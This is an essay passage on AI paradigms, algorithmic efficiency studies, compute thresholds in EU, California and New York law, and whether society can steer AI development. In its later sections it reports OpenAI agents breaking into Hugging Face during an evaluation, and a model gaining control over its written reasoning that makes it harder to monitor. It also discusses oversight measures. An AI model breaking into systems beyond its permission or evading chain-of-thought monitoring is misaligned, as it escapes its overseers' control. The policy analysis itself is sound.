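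Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in several senses. The broadest, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers a whole network of theory, values and goals. In a narrower sense, a paradigm is a single achievement that others take as their model. o1 was clearly a paradigm in the narrower sense, which is probably what most people mean when they call reasoning models a new paradigm.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, complained that Kuhn's account made scientific change "a mystical conversion". Lakatos instead judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and adjust a "protective belt" of other assumptions. If a planet strayed from its expected orbit, for example, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for another body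 that might be pulling on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains when keeping the core is reasonable. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if it only explains away failures afterwards.

The hard core of frontier AI might be the claim that a neural network trained by gradients becomes more capable with more computation and data. On that reading, mixture-of-experts, new kinds of attention and RLVR all belong to the protective belt. When larger pre-training runs gave disappointing results, developers kept the core and used the computation elsewhere. OpenAI's charts for o1 implied that scores would keep rising with more reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and over the next year they did. The programme therefore looks progressive, because the change led to a successful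 prediction and didn't just explain away the disappointing results. If the hard core includes learning from human text, however, RLVR changes the core, because the model learns from its own attempts.

William Abernathy and James Utterback studied manufacturing in the 1970s and found that industries often settle on a dominant design. In the early, fluid phase, companies change the product often and compete on what it can do. In the later, specific phase, they compete on cost and sell mostly undifferentiated products, according to Cunningham's summary of this work. Murmann and Frenken (2006) liken the dominant design to Kuhn's paradigm and describe the shift in research that comes with it, from new products to better ways of making them. *Interaction of design hierarchies* (Clark, 1985) treats a product as a hierarchy of design choices, so one choice can be settled while another is still open.

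That fits language models well. Nearly every new component in Kimi K3 saves computation, as expected in the specific phase. RLVR and longer answers changed what the product could do.

| Change | Kuhn | Lakatos | Dominant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | New puzzles, mostly old tools | Belt, unless human text is in the core | New product |
| Longer answers | Mostly the same puzzles and tools | Belt | New product |
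| MoE | Normal science | Belt | Cheaper production, now standard |
| New kinds of attention | Normal science | Belt | Cheaper production, no standard yet |
| Learning without gradients, if it won | Revolution | New core | New fluid phase |

### How earlier shifts felt to researchers

A new paradigm should also change how people work. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) asked 26 researchers in language processing about the shifts they had lived through. When statistical methods displaced hand-written rules in the 1990s, the field also adopted benchmarks. Before that, the field was so small that everybody knew everybody, and researchers judged each other's demonstrations by eye.

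The move to neural networks in the 2010s brought shared software. One researcher had spent about 90 percent of their time rewriting other people's methods from scratch, but no longer had to once papers came with code for a common toolkit. New students could get started in a few weeks instead of six months. The field also became more uniform. In 2021, 46.7 percent of the papers in its main archive cited BERT. Some linguists left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning.

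The changes since 2024 have made far fewer skills obsolete. An engineer who trained language models in 2023 could use the same toolkit, the same kind of chip and often the same base model two years later. The work did change, because companies now need many people to write tasks and automatic checks, but nobody had to leave the field because of RLVR.

Gururaja and colleagues also describe a cycle. After an important paper, researchers hurry to apply its method to everything. When the easy results run out, they study the method's flaws and look for something new. RLVR went through both stages within a year. Other developers copied o1, and then Yue and colleagues tested whether the training added any ability. But the interviewees saw such cycles around single methods as well as whole eras, so a cycle isn't evidence of a new paradigm. Most interviewees were also academics at Western universities,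 while companies, many of them in China, made the recent changes.

### Which innovations made training more efficient?

Another way to separate large changes from small ones is to measure them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) start from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and try to find which algorithms were responsible. They measure improvements by compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs C/f FLOPs to reach the result that an old one reaches with C, the gain is f.

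They first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time. Most changes, such as a better activation function or a new way to encode positions, gave a gain of less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. At this scale, the total stayed below 100 even with generous allowances for what they hadn't tested.

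The missing efficiency seems to come from changes whose value grows with the amount of computation. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls as a·C^(−α) under the old method and as b·C^(−β) under the new one. To match the new method at C, the old one needs (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α) FLOPs, so

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1).

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but grows without limit as scale increases if β is larger. Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference in exponents between the transformer and the LSTM, an older kind of network that read text one token at a time. The table gives their estimates for a training run of the size typical in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

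| Innovation | Gain | Share | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% | Hardly |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% | |

The second row is the move from OpenAI's 2020 scaling rules, which put most extra computation into larger models, to Google DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rules, which increase model size and training text equally.

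So two innovations account for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct. The weak point is extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about five orders of magnitude below the scale in question, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Using the paper's earlier figures and a training budget nearly eight times as large, Epoch AI got a total above 20,000, which shows how much the answer depends on the chosen budget and the fitted exponents.

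The same models can also show rapid progress or none, depending on the baseline. A series of ever larger MoE transformers seems to become 63 percent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

### Are the changes since 2024 large or small by this standard?

The study stops at 2023, but the architectural changes since then look more like the small innovations it covers than like the transformer. K3's 2.5-fold gain over K2 comes partly from better training and data. The largest saving from looping in *SMELT* was only about 1.2-fold, though the saving grew with scale.

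*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examines a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest's records improved efficiency at a rate consistent with 1.6 times a year since 2019. None of the winning changes clearly grew more valuable with scale, and some probably work only on small models.

Better data may matter more than any of this. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, paired public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold (a factor of 1.57 a year for six years), less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would predict. Patel and his co-author acknowledge that the experiment understates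 the value of design, because much architectural work is meant to make very large runs possible. Gundlach suspects that the data itself improved by only two to four times, and that developers mainly learned to use it better, for example by not training on the same text a dozen times.

### What a measure of loss leaves out

All these studies concern pre-training, and most measure prediction loss, which RLVR doesn't aim to lower. They therefore miss gains from post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) shows that base models already come close to the best post-trained models with the same pre-training computation on tests of knowledge, but fall well short on mathematics and following instructions.

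Epoch AI tried to put reasoning on the same scale in August 2025. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models at different amounts of pre-training, found the amount at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's reasoning was worth about a ninefold increase in pre-training. For Claude models, the central estimate was tenfold, within a range of 1 to 100, and about half of the gain came from longer answers. So reasoning had an effect several times larger than MoE's factor of two, but the result combines the effect of training with that of extra computation that must be repeated for each question.

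Sometimes no finite multiplier can describe the change. Khatri and colleagues point out that one way of running reinforcement learning can start more slowly than another and still overtake it because it has a higher ceiling. If one method levels off at 50 percent and another at 60, no amount of computation will take the first to 55, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level is infinite.

RLVR may also depend on scale. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that RLVR began to work because base models had become good enough to earn some reward by themselves. Trying it on GPT-2 would probably have shown no improvement.

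These gaps help explain why published rates of progress vary so much. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses capability scores instead of loss, and measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing score falls. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2012 to 2023 is 2.1 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that even similar rates can refer to different things. Some concern training, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) concerns the price of running a model. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is about ten times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to narrow that range much.

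### Continuity, a new era or a break still to come

Those who stress continuity say that the models are still transformers, or at least close relatives. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which trained models on human chess games and then with RLVR, gives them some support. The loss after the first stage predicted how well the models played after the second, so the new method built predictably on the old one. But the similarity of the networks is a poor measure of how far the technology has come. Someone who had studied GPT-2 would find the known designs of 2026 mostly familiar, yet djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

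Kourabi and Patel make the best case for a new era. They write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI thinks that o3 may have had a newer base, which would weaken the example without overturning it. The claim describes 2025 better than 2026. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training, and K3 has almost three times as many weights as K2. Reinforcement learning became a second source of gains, and developers also returned to pre-training. Outsiders can't tell from the mathematical results how much each contributed, because they don't know how the companies trained the systems behind them.

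Others expect a new paradigm to come later. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent should learn what its actions will cause. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argue that AI will exhaust what it can learn from human data, and that agents should learn continually from their own experience. Their example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

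The proofs of 2026 show that a system which begins by imitating people can go beyond them. This is consistent with Sutton's view, since RLVR is itself a limited form of learning from experience. His demand for continual learning has still not been met, because the weights of the leading models stay fixed while people use them. Those models can learn a little within a single task. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out nearly all the unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights. It is also unclear whether models need less data than before. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suspects that developers have mostly widened and improved the data instead.

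*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) goes further, arguing that post-training adds no new principle of learning. On its scale, the base version of a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.06 and the reasoning version 0.11, a much smaller difference than that between any two families of models. The paper may be right, but its measure is a poor guide to what a model can do, because it hardly changes while the model becomes far better at mathematics.

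Yann LeCun has two objections, and they have fared differently. One is that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models avoid this because they can detect and correct their mistakes, so most errors don't make the final answer wrong. Long, correct proofs are strong evidence against the objection that errors accumulate in this way.

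LeCun's other objection is that models learn too little about the physical world from text. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes that a machine should learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of an action in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable detail. The machine would then plan by comparing the predicted outcomes. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then plan how a robot arm should move unfamiliar objects. Mathematical proofs don't test this objection. A fair test would have a language model and a world model each control the same robot in an ordinary kitchen.

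Even if LeCun is right, much of the current method would remain after the break. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer that Meta trained with backpropagation on GPUs.

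## Have laws and safety practice kept up?

Lawmakers wrote the first rules for frontier AI when the most reliable way to improve a model was a bigger training run. They needed a test to separate the models that might cause a catastrophe from the many that could not, and most chose training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Developers then found ways to make models more capable without increasing that total, in some cases by using computation it doesn't count.

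### Why lawmakers counted operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an imperfect proxy for ability, but the most suitable one at present, because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers have to reserve chips before training starts, so they can estimate the compute in advance and notify a regulator before the model exists, which no test of ability would allow.

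| Law | Training compute | Other tests | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ operations (guideline) | Produces language, or makes images or video from text | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Over 10²⁵ (presumption) | Ability can override the number | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
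| New York's RAISE Act | California's definition | The same revenue test | January 2027 |

The Commission's first draft set the lowest threshold at 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were academic ones that the law was not meant to cover.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets the law's actual test, which is whether its abilities match those of the most advanced models. A company above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't qualify, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), by contrast, the operation count alone decides whether a general-purpose model is a "frontier model". An earlier draft let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation,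 but legislators removed that power and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

New York amended its AI law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The original defined large developers by how much they spent on computing. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amendment also gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

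### Reinforcement learning counts

Both California and the EU count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute. California's SB 53 lists it along with fine-tuning and other material changes to an earlier model. The European Commission's guidelines include all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, even if it was used to generate text that was later discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation for all 100. By the same logic, it should count the failed attempts in RLVR. It can leave out the training of reward models and value models, and experiments that are only for its researchers to learn from.

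A company that builds on someone else's model can start with a base below the EU threshold and end up with a product well above it. Pre-training Kimi K2 took about 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Its successor, K2.5, is the base for Cursor's Composer 2.5. If K2.5 took at least as many operations as K2 and accounted for only 15 percent of Composer 2.5's total, as Cursor's launch graphic implies, that total was at least 2 × 10²⁵. The guidelines have a separate threshold for companies that modify another developer's model.

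The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as work on the same model. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by renaming the model after each round of post-training. If OpenAI did build o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base, they would count as one model with a running total.

### Mixture-of-experts weakens the link, and distillation nearly breaks it

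For dense models, the guidelines use the usual shortcut of six operations per parameter for each training token. For other networks, developers count the operations actually performed. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, while a dense model with K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters would reach it after 0.6 trillion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that mixture-of-experts raises the question of which computation should count.

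Counting operations still seems the better choice. If an MoE model is about twice as efficient as a dense one, as Gundlach and colleagues' comparison suggests, then 10²⁵ operations now achieve what used to take 2 × 10²⁵. That error is small for a threshold set at a round power of ten. The method also handles looped models correctly, because the second pass through a layer adds to the count.

Distillation causes a much larger error. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, it separates what a model can do from the training run that first produced the ability. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to an existing Qwen model. For the version with 32 billion parameters, that takes

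6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations,

or less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The guidelines let the developer leave out the computation that trained the parent model.

New York's original bill tried to address this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to JD Supra. But at $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilisation, the training in this example would cost about $1,700. The threshold was nearly 3,000 times higher, so the clause would not have applied. The final law follows California's on which models it covers (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*), and California's has no clause on distillation.

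### A model just below the threshold

None of these thresholds counts the computation a model uses to answer its users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the problem with hypothetical numbers. In its example, an ability takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers directly, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try many times.

A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 32 trillion tokens, would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the EU threshold. Its developer could later raise the limit on each task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. When the UK's AI Security Institute made the same change in its tests of leading models, the length of the cybersecurity tasks they could complete rose from about 2 hours of skilled work to about 14. The hypothetical model might gain less, but even a large gain would leave its training total unchanged.

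Adding the extra computation to the total would not solve the problem, because the total would then measure how much the model was used. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, and ignoring attention, each 50-million-token task takes 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the model would cross the threshold after 80,000 such tasks. It would also cross it after 4 billion ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens, even if none of them were difficult. Risk depends on how much computation someone can spend on a single task and how well the model performs with it.

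In the EU, the Commission could still designate this model because of its abilities, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. But the Commission would have to discover those abilities first, since developers have no duty to report a model that is close to the threshold but still below it.

### Is compute still a good first filter?

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to Ansari, Hooker's main point is that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that a model's abilities also depend on how people use it. Defenders reply that thresholds only have to identify models that deserve a closer look. Ansari agrees that thresholds are useful for this but says they can't be the whole system.

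The reply is good as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold, which becomes less likely each year. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models of late 2026 at around 10²⁷ operations. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer could match them with 10²⁵ operations in two years. Across Epoch AI's full range of estimates, it would take from about 14 months to more than six years.

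The number of models above the threshold is growing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's 10²⁵ within months. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, similarly objects that a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ would burden small companies. Raising a threshold helps those companies but lets more small but capable models through, and lowering it does the reverse.

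The Commission can change the EU's threshold and add benchmarks to it without new legislation, but it has been slow to use these powers. In October 2025, its research service published six studies on how to classify and test models, including one on the threshold (MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025)). By April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to an update, and Ansari lists 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September.

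Some proposals combined compute with other criteria from the start. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, also covered models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024 (*Thoughts on SB 1047*). Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would define a frontier model by a combination of compute, cost, test results, revenue and research spending.

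### What safety tests now have to cover

Tests of ability have a version of the threshold problem, because their results depend on the token budget. If an attacker can pay for far more tokens than the evaluators used, the test will understate what the attacker can do. The UK institute tests at several budgets, which is better because it shows whether the score is still rising. OpenAI similarly controlled for length of reasoning when it compared how well monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor.

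Larger token budgets make testing expensive. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens would cost at most $2,000, and less if many of those tokens are reread, since reread tokens are cheaper. Even at a tenth of that cost, a thousand attempts would come to $200,000, which is trivial for a leading developer but a lot for a small outside group.

Tests also have to continue after pre-training. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning grew especially during reinforcement learning, so a test of the base model would have missed it. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks throughout a model's life, with more thorough checks before key decisions. California's SB 53 requires a new report when a company releases a "substantially modified" model, and large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they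 decide what is substantial. A higher token limit doesn't change a model's weights, so it probably wouldn't count as a modification under SB 53, but the EU's continuous duty should cover it.

Companies also use models internally before they release them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late. SB 53 does better because it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

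American lawmakers now want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals for a government-run system of evaluations with the power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. A White House task force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

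It is unclear whether regulators have enough staff for this. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office is also asking experts how to run evaluations from inside companies (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

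### Which rules aged best?

| Rule tied to | Example | Effect of the new methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical quantity | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Misses distillation and longer answers | Needs regular updates |
| A company | $500 million in revenue | None | Misses rich start-ups without sales |
| An ability | The EU's "high-impact capabilities" | Results now depend on the token budget | Needs skilled testers |
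| An incident | SB 53's 15-day reports | None | Comes after the event |

Rules based on features of a company, such as its revenue, have held up best as methods changed. OpenAI's revenue is the same whether its models improve through pre-training, reinforcement learning or longer answers. But in California and New York, the heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both a revenue test and a compute threshold, so the revenue test only narrows the group that the compute threshold selects. A company with huge revenue and very capable models is exempt from both laws if it trained those models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A well-funded start-up like Yann LeCun's would avoid the heavier duties if it trained a frontier model before it had much revenue.

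Incident rules also apply regardless of method, but California's are narrow. A critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face may therefore not have been reportable under SB 53. The reporting duty also covers only models above the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it has the same weakness as that threshold. New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, at 72 hours (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*).

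The EU was right to make ability the legal test, with compute as a presumption, because the public has reason to worry about what models can do. But the EU defines high-impact abilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the bar to rise as those models improve. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack today will be just as able to in two years, but it may no longer meet the definition. A fixed list of dangerous tasks, each with a stated token budget, would avoid this problem.

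Of these tests, compute thresholds have lost the most accuracy as a measure of ability, but they are still the only ones that work before training begins. It makes sense to keep them for early notice and use the other tests to determine what a company must do. Such a system would take time to build. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

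## Does a developer's ability to switch mean that society can steer?

Better rules would take time to build, but perhaps there is still time. If developers can replace so much of the technology within two years, governments may be able to change its course once they are ready. The argument has four steps:

1. Between 2024 and 2026, developers replaced methods at several levels: architecture, training and computation at answer time.
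2. Methods that developers can replace so quickly and cheaply are not locked in.
3. Society can still steer what is not locked in.
4. AI is therefore still in the early phase that Collingridge described, when change is easy.

What people now know about AI strengthens the argument. Collingridge's car was easy to change only while nobody could predict its effects. By the end of 2026, people had seen AI agents break into a company, and OpenAI had measured how much harder its models were becoming to monitor. AI might then be a rare technology whose harms are visible while its methods are still easy to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) supports this hope, because it argues that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions and that deliberate regulation can address it. Upadhyaya (2026) similarly argues in *AI: Why We Can’t Stop (but Must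 Steer)* that the incentives to build AI are too strong for it to be stopped, but that it can still be steered.

The first step is true. The second is mostly true of architecture and post-training, although Meta needed a year and billions of dollars to change course well. It isn't true of gradient training, which no leading developer has replaced. The third step is the weakest, because it infers what society can do from what developers can do.

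### Who gets to choose?

In Collingridge's terms, a developer that can switch methods can correct its errors, but steering requires control by society. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as the requirements for intervening.

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of whether society can steer because its critics objected to a specific feature of its design. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that many more loops would make the chain of thought impossible to monitor. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said a law might be needed to stop laboratories from racing to lower their standards. But the critics learned of the design from the press two days before the release, and neither California's law nor New York's lets officials order a company to build a shallower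 network. The European Commission can restrict access to a model, but to do so it would have needed to know about the design and understand its risks.

A month earlier, OpenAI itself had decided to delay Astra because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the decision.

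Collingridge wanted different interest groups to share control of a technology and each hold a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how to give them real influence. The people who argued publicly about Astra were nearly all specialists, several of them former OpenAI employees, and none of the critics had a veto. Users could turn down the effort setting or choose another model, but they had no say in how the network reasons. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, and that "no one knows who's in charge" of making sure the right trend wins.

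A developer's freedom to redesign its models can even reduce public control. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that a technology's architecture is a form of regulation, because it shapes behaviour through design choices that lawmakers may never examine. Those choices are harder to examine when they change quickly.

Open-weight models give outsiders some power. Cursor, for example, changed Kimi K2.5 without having any say in how Moonshot is run. But if everyone can change their own copy of a model, no one can enforce a collective decision about it.

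### What have developers given up for safety?

Fast change may all be in one direction. In *Which way?*, Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018) ask three questions about innovation: which way, who says, and why? On the first question, the changes since 2024 have fairly clearly been towards greater capability and efficiency. Reinforcement learning and longer answers made models more capable, while mixture-of-experts, new kinds of attention and 4-bit weights saved computation or memory. Developers adopted none of these mainly to make models safer.

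The absence of lock-in is not enough to make a developer choose a safer method. Flexibility makes switching easier, but the developer still needs something to gain. If the safer method makes a model slower or less capable, the developer loses by adopting it. It won't switch, however easy switching is, because it doesn't count the benefit to everyone else.

Improvements in ability can help safety too. Pachocki's example is reasoning models, which gave monitors a chain of thought to read. But nobody had to sacrifice performance to get that benefit, so the example doesn't show what developers will do when safety and performance conflict. Better evidence would be a decision in which a developer gave something up for safety, and OpenAI has described several that may qualify.

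| OpenAI's decision | Known cost | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Astra's depth within twice GPT-4's | None published | More depth may not have been worthwhile |
| Not training directly on written reasoning | None published | Readable reasoning also helps its own research |
| Hiding o1-preview's reasoning from users | Users could not read it | It also made the model harder to copy |
| Pausing reinforcement learning | Two weeks, with a larger run still on hold afterwards | It followed a serious incident |
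| Monitoring more training and testing | About 20% of the computation it monitors | It also protects OpenAI's own systems |

The limit on depth is weak evidence. A third pass added little in Nanbeige4.2, so OpenAI may have given up nothing by limiting depth to keep Astra's reasoning legible. According to a comment on the forum post *What is neuralese?*, outsiders have no direct evidence for the limit, and researchers worry that OpenAI is gradually eroding its earlier commitments. Collingridge favoured small steps because people can correct them, but a series of small steps can also lead a company to a position it would never have adopted all at once.

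The rule against training on written reasoning is better evidence, because OpenAI has described it as an "ongoing commitment" and Meta has chosen differently. Meta's penalty for long thinking in Muse Spark saves computation but applies training pressure to the reasoning itself. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of what it gives up by following the rule.

Pachocki says that OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning presentable, and only secondarily to stop rivals from training on it. Hiding the reasoning helped OpenAI to monitor the model but made it harder for the public to do so. The commercial motive may also favour opaque designs in future because, as Kahn notes, reasoning that a model doesn't write down is harder for rivals to copy.

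The pause and the monitoring more clearly take time and computing power away from development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to pause the work. If all of a fixed computing budget went to monitored work, and monitoring added 20 percent to the computing needed, about 83 percent of the budget (1/1.2) would remain for the work itself.

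That is a real sacrifice, but OpenAI made it after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune quotes Roon, a popular AI commentator, who welcomed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic but wanted the next one to come before any loss of control. Some people in the industry also credited the pauses to a public letter that both companies had endorsed. If they are right, outside pressure played a part, but the companies still chose whether to respond to it.

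Developers can also change their minds, and a safety measure that is easy to adopt may be just as easy to abandon. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026.

### Is there time to learn what a method does?

Recent work on AI, such as *The Moral Check* (2026), usually presents Collingridge's dilemma as one early phase followed by one late phase. But when methods change often, each new method has its own early phase. This creates more chances to intervene, but each may pass before anyone knows enough to use it.

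OpenAI's research on monitoring shows how quickly knowledge can go out of date. In March 2026, OpenAI judged that models had little control over their chains of thought and that this control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. Six months later, Astra had much more control. OpenAI had warned that it didn't know whether the earlier result would last, and had promised to measure this control in future system cards. Regular measurement caught the change, but this was a danger researchers had already thought of.

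The effects of several simultaneous changes are also hard to separate. The November study by OpenAI looked at pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Even if each had only two versions, testing every combination would take 2⁴ = 16 models. No company is likely to train that many frontier models for a study, so researchers have to rely on smaller experiments and indirect measures. The study did reach the general conclusion that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, but it appeared about ten weeks after Astra's release.

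Other effects of a technology become visible only after many people use it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* notes that this happened with many risks of generative AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told the publication Transformer that language models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

This objection is strong for risks that depend on a particular method, such as the effect of looping on monitoring, but weaker for risks that come from what a model can do. The harm from a cyberattack hardly depends on whether the model that helped with it uses full or sparse attention, so what people learn about that danger stays useful through several changes of design.

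Regulators also don't have to wait for complete knowledge. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares early intervention to border closures in a pandemic, which work best before anyone has all the facts. But early rules can become a burden. CFG, a European think tank, worries that the EU's AI Act may commit institutions to a path that doesn't match how AI develops.

Drawing on Collingridge's work, Genus and Stirling suggest that people can judge a technology by qualities they can already observe, such as openness, flexibility and reversibility, instead of trying to predict its consequences. Opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research wants companies to report, is one such quality.

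### Money, habits and rivals

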